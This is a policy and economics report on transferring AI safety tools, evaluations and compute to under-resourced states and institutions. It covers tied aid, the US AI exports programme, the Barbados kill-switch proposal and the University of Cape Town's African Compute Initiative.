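# Transferring AI safety tools, compute and evaluations to under-resourced states and institutions

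## What is transferred, and what recipients lack

Many governments and research bodies cannot test the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people in their countries use. AI companies, foundations, richer states and United Nations bodies now give them some of what they lack, or propose to. A transfer is a resource that a provider gives a recipient for free or below the market price: money, equipment, computing time, software, access to a model, or the time of trained staff. Recipients are usually under-resourced, meaning that they lack the money, staff, hardware or access to test or govern AI systems on their own. Some recipients are in rich countries.

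Suppose a health regulator must decide whether public clinics may keep using a chatbot that answers patients' questions and drafts advice for nurses. Many of the patients speak a language in which nobody has written test questions for such a system. The regulator employs doctors and lawyers but no engineers, and it owns no graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run. The developer has published safety results, but nearly all of them are for English, so they cannot show whether the chatbot is safe for these patients. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a group of 40 scientists found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, cites a medical translation model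 that fails in an untested language as one of the ordinary AI harms that African countries face.

### Safety tools, evaluations and compute

A safety tool is software for testing, filtering or monitoring AI systems. One common type sends a few thousand prompts to a model and stores the replies. Another screens a chatbot's replies to patients and blocks any it classifies as dangerous. Tools are the easiest resource to give away because software costs almost nothing to copy. The expense comes later, from paying someone to install the tool, connect it to a clinic's system and repair the connection when the developer changes its model.

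A filter reflects its makers' assumptions about what is dangerous. The United Nations panel gives the example of an AI-assisted scam in East Africa, which might use mobile money services and local languages and which safeguards developed elsewhere may miss. Some tools need deeper access than an ordinary customer has. For example, a classifier can estimate whether a model's answer is honest from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing the answer. Outsiders can use such a classifier on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to those activations.

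An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For the clinic chatbot, doctors who speak each language would have to write realistic questions and agree on which answers are acceptable. Staff would then put each question to the chatbot several times, because its answers vary, and doctors would mark the replies. Asking 500 questions in three languages, four times each, would produce 6,000 replies. At three minutes a reply, marking them would take 300 hours, or about two months of one doctor's working time. Much of the work would have to be repeated after the developer's next update. Software can do some of the marking once someone has checked that it marks well in each language.

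Computing time can be a small part of the cost of an evaluation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that one full attempt by an AI model at a simulated attack on a company's network cost about £65. Building that kind of simulated environment costs more than writing a quiz, and the UN panel found that few organisations have invested enough in doing so. Tests also become less useful over time, because models may memorise the answers to public tests during training and now score almost perfectly on a growing number of older ones. Evaluators increasingly keep their questions private to prevent memorisation.

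Testers also need the right access. In July 2026, a British and an American AI safety institute (government bodies that test advanced models) compared a Chinese model's hacking ability with that of leading American models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most the models could do. A regulator with an ordinary customer account can test only the version with the safeguards on. That may be enough for checking a clinic chatbot, but not for finding out what the underlying model can do.

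Compute is the computing power used to train, run or test AI models. Engineers usually measure it in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is the use of one GPU for an hour. The form of compute a recipient needs depends on the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, so sensitive data such as patients' records can stay in the country and the producer cannot revoke access. A closed model runs only where its developer allows, so a regulator cannot test it on its own GPUs. The regulator instead needs credits, a prepaid allowance to use one company's models or cloud service.

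Recipients of hardware also need the infrastructure to run it. The United Nations Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) lists secure data storage, sufficient energy and a stable internet connection, alongside computing power, as parts of the minimum infrastructure. Compute credits spare recipients most of these requirements, but only until the credits run out.

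Each of the three resources therefore achieves very little without the other two. A test set in the right language is of little use until somebody has a model to run it on and the skill to interpret the results. Even a clear result changes nothing if the regulator has no power to suspend the chatbot. The UN panel describes a case from India that shows the same dependence in the use of AI. AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people there for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and saved thousands from preventable blindness, because a care network already existed to treat the people identified by the screening. When the United Nations (2026) released the panel's report, its envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist."

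### The size of the gap

Compute is the best measured of the things recipients lack. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the United States held about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China held 15 per cent. The UN panel gives the same split for the 500 largest known clusters, which leaves 10 per cent for all other countries.

Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Such shares go out of date quickly because the total is growing so fast. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and is now equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

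Countries at the other end of the scale have no computing power to rent. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions (sites where customers can rent computing power) in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. They call a place without GPUs a "Compute Desert". An institution there can usually run a limited model on conventional servers or send its data to a provider abroad.

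These figures probably overstate the obstacle to testing. They mostly reflect the capacity to train models and serve them to huge numbers of users, and checking one clinic chatbot takes a tiny fraction of that. Running a model has also become much cheaper. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes objects that cheap access through a foreign company's service replaces dependence on hardware with dependence on a platform, which is a fair objection where patients' records are at stake. For the evaluation itself, staff and model access seem to be tighter limits than compute.

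Evidence on skills and institutions is thinner and mostly indirect. The UN panel concluded that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, told a meeting at the UN in September 2026 that most states will not be able to assess these models for years, and that "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial", according to KT Press' *AI Governance Cannot Be Inclusive Without Countries That Do Not Build AI* (2026).

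In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states had no national AI strategy, and among the least developed countries the share was 84 per cent, according to the United Nations financing report. Both shares have probably fallen since. Stanford HAI found that more than half of newly adopted strategies came from developing countries that were new to the field. A strategy is weak evidence of capacity, however, since many countries that have one lack a clear plan for carrying it out. The UN report also sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, and most of those in the lowest tier have neither a strategy nor reliable power and connectivity.

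Cybersecurity offers another rough measure. High-income countries host more than 500 computer security incident response teams, which detect and deal with cyberattacks. Only six low-income countries have a team in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the sector's worldwide association. Both figures appear in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* and rest on a World Bank note from 2024. The first counts teams and the second counts countries, so the ratio between them means little. According to World Bank experts cited by Biometric Update, 20 per cent of low-income countries have a fully functional team.

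Such teams do not evaluate AI models, but they have to deal with the attacks that models make possible. In December 2025 hackers used Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, to attack government agencies in Mexico. They took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to the World Bank.

This does not mean that every country needs a complete testing laboratory. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon depends mainly on the model, so one competent evaluation could serve the whole world if others trusted it and could read it. Testing whether a chatbot gives safe advice in a particular clinic has to happen on site, because the result depends on the language, the nurses and the patients' illnesses. Nsengiyumva proposes a regional approach between global and local testing, in which Rwanda's National AI Agency would host shared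 testing and help other African countries build the expertise.

### Who provides, and why

AI companies can give model access, credits and testing software. Chip and cloud firms can offer hardware and computing time, and foundations mostly give money. States pay for compute and lend staff from their safety institutes. UN bodies give advice, training and assessments. The UN Development Programme's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) reports that the agency completed 26 national AI assessments between 2024 and 2026 in response to demand from governments, and that ten more were under way.

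Providers can most easily justify these transfers to their own taxpayers or shareholders on the grounds that AI risks cross borders. Gill made this argument in November 2026, before a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados, when he told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that countries' capacity to assess these cross-border risks "remains deeply uneven". A provider that thinks this way is helping partly to protect itself. It also learns about failures in languages its staff do not speak, which may otherwise stay hidden until they cause harm.

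Recipients most often appeal to fairness, and some providers now do too. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that South Korea's president proposed a Global AI Hub that same week so that no country would miss the technology's basic benefits. It also reports that Pakistan supported calls to slow the most advanced AI but warned that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping".

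Commercial interest is less prominent in public statements, though it is easy to see. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's worldwide traffic within six months of its launch, according to the World Bank, and the UN panel notes that wider access to compute would open new markets for suppliers. In the poorest countries, however, returns are often too low to attract enough private investment, according to the United Nations financing report, which leaves domestic revenue, aid and philanthropy as sources of funding.

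States may also give aid to gain influence. China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) treats it as a bid for developing countries' support.

Most providers probably have several of these reasons at once. A gift can still be useful when the motives are mixed, but the motives help predict its terms. A company looking for customers tends to give credits for its own products, and a government that fears cyberattacks tends to pay for tests of hacking ability. Recipients have less say over what they get than buyers, who can write their needs into a contract.

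These transfers carry five risks. The first is running costs. Donated equipment still needs power, repairs and staff, and high public debt leaves many developing countries little room for expensive AI policies, as Grigorian (2026) points out in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*. The second is lock-in, where a recipient has built so much around one supplier that it stays even when a better choice exists. The third is withdrawal by the provider or its government. In June 2026, a US export directive led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models worldwide and, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. The fourth is the conflict of interest that arises when a company supplies both the model and the means of judging it. The United Nations panel found that developers already design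 most of the methods for evaluating their own models' safety. The fifth is imported priorities. Recipients may spend scarce staff time on the provider's concerns, such as biological weapons, while nobody examines the credit-scoring systems that, in Orembo's example, shut informal workers out of finance.

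## How a transfer differs from a sale

Suppose the regulator responsible for the clinic chatbot needs testing software. It can buy a licence for $200,000 or accept the same software free from the company that made the chatbot. The two copies are identical on delivery, but the sale and the transfer differ in who settles the terms and in what the regulator can do if the software does not work.

### Terms, upkeep and exit

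A regulator buying software would write down what the software has to do, including the languages it must handle, and ask several firms to bid. In a transfer, the provider usually starts with what it already has. The recipient can try to negotiate, but often it can only take the offer or go without.

A buyer usually owes nothing more once it has paid. The recipient of a transfer has vaguer obligations. The provider may hope for a joint press release, a copy of the test results or a friendly hearing when the recipient next buys software, and the written agreement may mention none of this. A regulator that uses free tools from a chatbot's developer may find it awkward to publish a bad result about that chatbot, even if nobody asks it to hold back.

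A purchase contract normally fixes a delivery date and a standard of performance, and the buyer can withhold part of the payment until the software passes its tests. Recipients of a transfer should also ask for written obligations, but these are harder to enforce because common-law courts generally will not enforce a bare promise of a gift. Many software licences also limit the supplier's liability to the fees the customer has paid, which makes the limit zero for free software.

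The user pays for most of the upkeep in both cases, but this is easier to forget with a gift. If upkeep costs $40,000 a year, the bought software costs $400,000 over five years, including the purchase price, and the free copy costs $200,000. The gift is still cheaper, but an official who expected it to cost nothing has to find $200,000. In a tender, the regulator would have asked bidders for the five-year cost before choosing.

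A seller who stops supplying a product early normally breaks a contract and has to compensate the buyer, whereas the provider in a transfer can usually stop when its budget or strategy changes. The recipient is also formally free to stop whenever it likes, but it then has to buy a replacement with money it never set aside and retrain staff who know only the donated product.

Sellers also learn from lost sales. If the software handles the patients' languages badly, the regulator does not renew its licence, and the seller has a reason to ask why. A provider loses no revenue when a gift fails. The recipient may keep quiet for fear of losing the next grant, while the provider's staff keep counting the institutions that signed up. Providers can check how much recipients use a tool and whether it has changed any decisions, but they have to do so deliberately.

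### A shut-off right as a condition of sale

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued the buyer's case at the AI safety summit her country hosted in November 2026. She agreed that an AI company should pay when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank's systems. She also agreed that Barbados needs a "kill switch", a way for the government to block the company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale", she said, that the buyer can end it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

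A company that wants Barbados's money has a reason to accept such a condition, but one that is giving its product away has much less reason, because it loses no revenue if the recipient declines. Recipients have some bargaining power when the provider wants good publicity, local data or future customers. However, they can rarely be sure how much the provider wants these things, and they may badly need what it is offering.

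A government can already stop using its own account with an AI company. In Mottley's emergency, it would also have to cut off banks, clinics and other private customers. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that the simplest way to cut off a model in a foreign data centre is to disconnect its users. Suppliers and their governments can already do this, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed. Mottley's condition would also give the buyer the power to disconnect users, while the seller would keep its own.

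The condition could have only a limited effect, because a contract binds only the parties who signed it. The agent that hacks the bank might belong to a customer in another country who has never dealt with Barbados. Cutting off Barbadian users would not stop that attack, and compensation would depend on liability law. Mottley seemed to allow for this when she said that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power.

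Barbados also has fewer than 300,000 people, so losing its custom would matter little to a large AI company. In a video message to the summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested stronger pressure, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. According to allAfrica, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. If enough countries set the same condition, refusing it would become expensive, but so far they have not. The German newspaper Berliner Zeitung reported in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* that the summit's closing statement was a political appeal, not an agreement.

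### The American programme for AI exports

A US government programme for exporting AI shows what a sale between states and large companies looks like. The Department of Commerce set out the terms in the Federal Register (2026) in April. It originally named the programme the American AI Exports Program, but has since replaced "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence". Companies apply as consortia, and each consortium must offer a "full-stack" package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, cybersecurity, and applications for fields such as health or farming.

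American content should normally make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value. Americans must also own and control at least 51 per cent of any company that owns a model in the package. There are exceptions for some open-weight models and, in rare cases, for a foreign company supplying its own country. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

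Foreign governments and companies choose from a "menu" of approved packages and don't have to take every layer. This gives them more choice than most recipients of gifts, but the US Commerce Department decides what goes on the menu, approving packages it judges to be in the American national interest. An application is stronger if it targets a market where a buyer is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern, so a state with a Chinese offer may get more attention than one without.

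Training for local staff is optional. The five layers do not include independent evaluation, so a regulator that wants to test the models itself would have to negotiate that right.

Commerce received 78 applications and in November 2026 approved 33 consortia under 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Approved consortia get priority when the government reviews their export licences, as Stan reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Approval does not include an export contract, and applicants did not have to name a buyer. Commerce was due to open a second route on 30 November for groups that form around a particular deal. These groups need to supply only the layers that the deal requires.

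The US Export-Import Bank (EXIM) provides finance by lending to foreign buyers of American goods or guaranteeing their loans. Its board approved an AI scheme on 21 May, as Caldwell reported in *Agency Approves ExportAI Initiative in Trump Tech Dominance Push* (2026), and the bank expects it to release "potentially billions" of dollars. Medium-term deals can get insurance and loan guarantees, and long-term deals can also get direct loans. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that Commerce must approve the export licence for sensitive items, such as advanced chips, before the bank can close a financing deal. The bank has also relaxed its rules to count more foreign-made content. In one EXIM illustration, this raises the bank's support for a deal by more than $80 million, or about a third.

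The buyer has to repay the loan, so it is not a gift, but it restricts what the buyer can purchase, as a tied gift does. Nextgov's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026) reports that the scheme links the bank's support to technology that Commerce has approved or designated for sale abroad. A buyer that depends on the loan therefore cannot use it for a cheaper system from elsewhere.

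The largest recent deal is with Qatar, although Commerce did not present it as part of the export programme. Washington agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies will operate. The deal sets rules on physical and remote access to the chips and on checking customers' identities, and American officials will monitor compliance. So even a very rich buyer has accepted continuing supervision by the seller's government.

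Other paying customers have less certainty. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The bureau considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian firm that can pay may therefore have to wait for a decision in Washington, while an exempt American competitor in Brazil does not.

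Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the AI exports programme could end up approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. If so, it will do little for the poorest countries, which attract few private sellers.

### A purchase that left the buyer dependent

EXIM loans and guarantees also helped to finance one of the best-known failures in technology exports, a nuclear power station that the Philippines ordered from the American company Westinghouse in the 1970s. The plant, at Bataan, west of Manila, cost more than $2 billion and never operated. The government shelved it in 1986, after the fall of President Ferdinand Marcos and the accident at Chernobyl, but kept repaying the debt until 2007.

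The Philippines paid for the Bataan plant under a contract and still ended up with a debt to foreign lenders and a plant it could not use. Paying gives bargaining power to the people who negotiate the purchase, but the country benefits only if they act in its interest and have staff who can judge the seller's offer. Allegations of corruption surrounded the Bataan contract.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because a reactor has only one use, while a state can resell chips or put them to other work. But chips lose value quickly, so an idle data centre would soon be worth much less than the loan that paid for it.

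The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, offers another kind of help. At a government's request, it sends specialists from several countries to compare a plant with the agency's published safety standards. In 2008, when the Philippines was considering reviving the Bataan nuclear plant, an IAEA team advised the government on how to have the plant inspected and on the skills and institutions a nuclear programme needs. The team did not judge whether the plant was usable and left the decision to the government.

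The agency did not sell reactors, so its advice did not carry a manufacturer's conflict of interest. Such advice also helps a regulator question the next supplier, though a government can ignore it. Evaluators giving similar advice on AI would also have far fewer agreed standards to rely on than nuclear inspectors do.

### Tied aid and its cost

Tied aid is aid that the recipient must spend on goods or services from the donor's own country or company. The standard estimate of its cost comes from the economist Catrinus Jepma's study *The Tying of Aid*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 1991. Jepma found that tying typically raised the cost of the goods and services by 15 to 30 per cent. A supplier has little reason to cut its price when it knows the customer cannot buy elsewhere.

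The estimate is old and comes from ordinary development projects rather than cloud computing, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the mark-up today. In 2001 the OECD's donor countries agreed to untie most aid to the least developed countries. The agreement leaves out stand-alone technical cooperation, which includes much training and advice, and does not apply to gifts from companies.

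Credits for one company's service are a clear case of tying. Suppose a cloud company gives a research institute $1 million in credits, and a rival sells equally good computing for 20 per cent less. The rival would charge $800,000 for the same amount of computing, so the credits are worth $800,000 to the institute. With $1 million in cash, the institute could buy 25 per cent more computing from the rival. The donor's computing therefore costs 25 per cent more than the rival's, which is within Jepma's range.

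The loss can be larger or smaller, depending on what the institute needs.

| The institute's situation | Value of the credits to it | Loss compared with $1 million in cash |
|---|---|---|
| It needs $1 million of computing at the donor's prices | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| It needs $400,000 of computing at the donor's prices and would spend the rest of the cash on staff | $320,000 | $680,000 |
| It needs $1 million of computing at the donor's prices, and moving its work to the rival would cost $250,000 | $1 million | None |

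The second situation is probably the most common among institutions that test AI, since they often spend more on people than on computing and cannot pay staff, such as doctors, in cloud credits. In the third situation, the credits keep their full value only because the institute is already locked in, since moving would cost more than the $200,000 it would save.

The alternative to $1 million in credits is often a smaller sum in cash, perhaps $300,000, because credits can cost a company much less than their list price. That cash would buy computing worth $375,000 at the donor's prices. An institute that can use more computing than that should take the credits if it can pay its staff from other funds. Tied help can therefore be worth accepting, but $1 million in credits should not be recorded in the accounts as $1 million in cash.

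### Paying with market access or safety commitments

Some arrangements fall between a gift and a sale. The United Nations financing report proposes that companies supply services such as compute credits and training at cost or below market rates, in exchange for access to emerging markets and skilled workers. A matching service would connect them with recipient countries, and resources would go only to countries that asked for them, in line with their national AI strategies. Waiting for a request would give recipients more say over what they get. Tying resources to a national strategy would protect them less, because most of the countries with the least AI capacity do not have one.

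The proposal does not define access to a market. It might mean a chance to meet local universities and start-ups, which costs a government little, or preference in public purchasing, which can cost more than the gift is worth. Suppose a ministry accepts $1 million in credits and later buys software from the same company without a tender. If it pays 15 per cent more than the $10 million price that competing bids would have produced, the extra $1.5 million exceeds the value of the credits.

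The United Nations report also suggests that creditor countries cancel debts in exchange for equivalent investment in AI. The debtor would save on repayments, but it would have to spend the money on AI even if its hospitals needed it more.

A state might also accept safety rules in exchange for a transfer. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that access to advanced AI could give states a reason to join an international governance regime, although it calls the idea speculative. One institution it describes, a "Frontier AI Collaborative", would be a partnership of governments and companies that spreads access to the most advanced systems. The paper compares this partly with the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries whose normal supply fails. It also notes that developers may be unwilling to export to countries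 with unsuitable rules, so adopting safety standards could make it easier to buy AI as well as to receive it.

Ho and colleagues raise two problems with the Collaborative. The same general-purpose model can be used for both useful and dangerous purposes, which may limit how widely it can be shared. Many underserved societies also lack the infrastructure and training to use it, and an offer of access will not persuade a government that can do little with the model.

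This bargain also conflicts with the aim of building lasting capacity. The promise of access keeps states inside a regime only while the provider can withdraw that access. A country that learns to run and test good models on its own needs the provider less, so it has less reason to keep to the rules. Providers could avoid this conflict by giving training and test sets unconditionally and attaching conditions only to the most capable models.

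It is also unclear how much the bargain would improve safety. Most under-resourced states do not develop frontier models, so their promises would restrain few of the companies that do. Their rules would matter more if they host large data centres or if criminals use AI from within their borders. The Qatar deal is already somewhat like this bargain, except that Qatar is paying for the chips as well as accepting the security conditions.

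### Whether any transfer is one-sided

Providers nearly always get something back. The United Nations report presents capacity-building as an investment rather than charity. States that support nuclear safety abroad reduce the risk of an accident that could affect them. Even a company that lets anyone download a testing tool without conditions may improve its reputation and lead others to learn its methods.

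A transfer can benefit the provider without being a sale, because some of the provider's gains do not depend on what the recipient does later. A company that gives a regulator free software keeps any good publicity it earns, whether or not the regulator ever buys anything. Other gains depend on the recipient's later decisions, such as buying more computing when the credits run out, sending data to the provider's servers or supporting the donor government in an international vote. These gains resemble what a seller receives from a buyer, and the provider has a reason to press for them. A recipient can protect itself by asking about them before it accepts and by putting limits on them in writing.

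Data is the easiest of these gains to overlook. If the clinic chatbot's developer supplied free computing for the regulator's test and received the marked replies in return, it would get two months of a doctor's work in languages its own staff may not speak, which could easily be worth more than the computing. The regulator could reasonably ask for something in exchange, such as a commitment to correct the dangerous answers by a fixed date. It should also keep some of the questions private to check whether the developer has fixed the underlying problem or only trained the chatbot on the test.

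## A public grant of compute: the African Compute Initiative in Cape Town

The British and Canadian governments are paying for a GPU cluster at the University of Cape Town (UCT). A cluster is a group of servers joined by a fast network that can share one large job or run many small ones. UCT calls the project the African Compute Initiative and will open it to researchers elsewhere in Africa. The university will run the machines itself, so no company can cut off its access, as a provider of cloud credits could. It will also have to keep them running after the funding ends.

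### The funders and the plan

The money comes through AI for Development (AI4D), a programme of Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in poorer countries. IDRC started the programme with Sweden's aid agency in 2020 and began a second phase with Britain in 2024. A year later AI4D had 12 research labs at public universities in 11 African countries, according to the FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), an annual review. The reviewers gave the programme an A+, but they were the FCDO's own programme managers, and most of their targets counted activities such as events and publications.

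Official accounts give different figures for the programme's funding. The University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) describes it as a £58 million partnership that both countries fund. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026) gives £58 million as Britain's contribution alone. The FCDO's earlier review put the British share at £53 million and the total at £63.6 million.

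The compute project gets a small part of this. Its budget is 8.37 million Canadian dollars (about US$6 million) over 36 months, according to IDRC's project record, *Africa Compute Initiative*. The budget also covers cloud computing access and research into what African AI developers need, so the cluster itself will cost less than the full amount.

UCT announced its plans in March 2026. It aims to have the cluster working within 12 months, with about 100 active users in the first year and 300 at five or more institutions by the end of the third year. It will hire four more technical staff and install solar panels on its upper campus. Annette Hübschle, a researcher at the university, will lead a study of who gets access to the cluster and what keeps others out. The two donors are paying for the study through the Mozilla Foundation.

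Neither the university nor its funders appear to have announced the number or type of GPUs in the cluster. UCT expects it to be the largest in Africa, but only among university GPU clusters for AI research. South African companies have bigger plans. *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* (Moyo, 2026) describes a commercial cluster with more than 50 servers. Another company, Cassava Technologies, received 3,000 GPUs for a site in South Africa, according to Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US$700m AI data centre rollout across Africa*.

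The Cape Town project was still at the design stage in mid-2026. Researchers, engineers and funders met there in May to discuss what to build, who should use it and how to govern it. *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* (Thwani, 2026) lists the technical design and the scale of demand among the questions for the next phase. The cluster does not seem to have opened by early December, and UCT's deadline is March 2027.

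### From servers to usable computing time

A host can't use GPUs until its building can power and cool them. *SA gets a 400-GPU AI cloud* (Goldstuck, 2026) reports that the commercial cluster's servers draw up to 109 kilowatts per rack of 64 GPUs and need liquid cooling. An ordinary rack of university servers often draws less than 10 kilowatts, so a host may need new cables, pumps and backup power before it can switch on one rack. If the power fails during a two-week training run, researchers lose all progress since the last saved copy.

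GPUs that train one model together exchange data constantly, so a slow network between them leaves expensive chips idle. A fast internet connection matters less. UCT plans to let researchers with unreliable internet prepare a job, submit it when they have a connection and collect the results later.

Administrators install software, replace failed parts, create accounts and keep intruders out. UCT already has a team for this work because it hosts ilifu, a research cloud that has served astronomers and biologists since 2015 and has more than 600 active users. The new cluster will use the same open-source software for managing servers and storage. A university without such a team would have to build one while its new hardware aged.

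The staff must also decide whose work runs first. A scheduler is a program that queues jobs and assigns GPUs according to rules that people set. Suppose one laboratory wants 32 GPUs for two weeks to train a speech model, and 50 students each want one GPU for an afternoon. If every user gets an equal share, the speech model may never run. Putting the laboratory first could make the students wait two weeks. Georgina Rakotonirainy, a statistician at UCT, told the May workshop that equal shares, equal waiting times, equal access for institutions and help for under-represented groups can conflict with one another.

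UCT's targets count users and institutions, so meeting them would not show how widely the cluster is shared. The cluster could meet its third-year target with 296 users in Cape Town and one at each of four other universities. Hübschle's study would be more useful if it also reported the GPU hours each institution received.

New users need training, since a badly written job can occupy a GPU for days without making much use of it. UCT plans workshops, mainly for early-career researchers. In 2026, Mozilla ran a survey at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African AI conference, and found that skills, funding and institutional support mattered alongside compute.

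Shikoh Gitau, founder of the Kenyan technology company Qhala, has seen computers go unused for lack of such preparation. She told a session at India's AI summit in February 2026 that when she worked for the African Development Bank, some computers it had bought had still never been switched on three years later (transcript in Digital Watch, *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, 2026). She expected the same to happen to GPUs in countries without the power, staff or data to use them. Her account is an anecdote, and she gave no numbers.

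### Running costs after the grant

The table gives a rough estimate of the yearly cost, based on a guess that the cluster has eight servers with eight GPUs each. At $450,000 a server, the hardware would cost $3.6 million, or 60 per cent of the project's budget, which is probably near the upper limit of what the grant allows. The table also assumes that the 64 GPUs are busy 70 per cent of the time and draw as much power as those in the commercial cluster. The prices and salaries are assumptions too, not UCT's figures.

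| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, including cooling | 936 megawatt-hours at 12 US cents a kilowatt-hour | $110,000 |
| Four technical staff | $45,000 each | $180,000 |
| Repairs and support contracts | 5 per cent of the servers' price | $180,000 |
| **Running cost** | | **$470,000** |
| Saving for new servers | $3.6 million over five years | $720,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,190,000** |

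The university could therefore keep the cluster running for about $470,000 a year, but would need two and a half times as much to replace it when it wears out. The solar panels should produce 220 to 240 megawatt-hours a year, about a quarter of the electricity in this estimate, which would save less than $30,000.

Replacement is the largest cost because GPUs lose value quickly. Rob Simmonds, who helps run ilifu, told the workshop that "the largest depreciation in a cluster comes in the first 18 months". He argued that starting early and running reliably matter more than maximum performance. Even if the servers lost value evenly over five years, each idle month would waste $60,000.

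UCT has named three ways to sustain the cluster in the long term: including it in the university's normal computer replacement cycle, working with research networks, and possibly charging industry partners. None of these yet commits anyone to pay a particular sum, so the university will probably pay most of the cost.

Selling GPU time to companies would leave less for the researchers the donors meant to help. At 70 per cent use, 64 GPUs provide about 392,000 GPU hours a year. If companies paid $5 an hour, UCT would have to sell 24 per cent of those hours to cover the running cost, and 61 per cent to pay for replacement as well.

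The donors may not be able to continue their funding. AI4D ends on 31 March 2029. If the cluster opens in March 2027 and UCT counts its three years from then, the third year will end a year after the programme does. According to ICTworks, a site that covers technology in international development, the FCDO has allocated its technology directorate only £70 million for the three years to March 2029. Existing commitments to AI4D could absorb much of that.

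The compute project has already lost one donor, the United States Agency for International Development, which the US government closed in 2025. IDRC's record describes the project partly as a partnership with the agency, and the FCDO reviewers recorded that the agency had agreed to co-fund the work before its "restructure". In June 2025, IDRC set aside 1.5 million Canadian dollars for compute, according to its *Addressing the global AI challenge* (2025), though it did not present this as a replacement for the US funding.

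A recipient that controls its hardware can still depend on donors for running costs. By 2029, laboratories in several countries may have planned doctorates and hired staff assuming that computing in Cape Town will be free. UCT would then have to cover the running costs itself, charge the laboratories or ask for another grant, and a donor who pays to keep the cluster running can decide what it is used for. The university would be in a stronger position if it settled now who will pay in the fourth year, even if that meant buying fewer GPUs.

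### What the African demand figure counts

At the February session in India, Gitau said that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU hours a year and has 5 per cent of that, or 125,000. If a GPU is in use 70 per cent of the time, it provides 6,132 hours a year, so by her figures Africa would need about 408 GPUs and have about 20.

Africa must have more than twenty GPUs, Gitau's figure for the whole continent. The 3,000 delivered to Cassava could alone provide more than 18 million GPU-hours a year, seven times the stated need. Even 64 GPUs in Cape Town would provide three times Gitau's figure.

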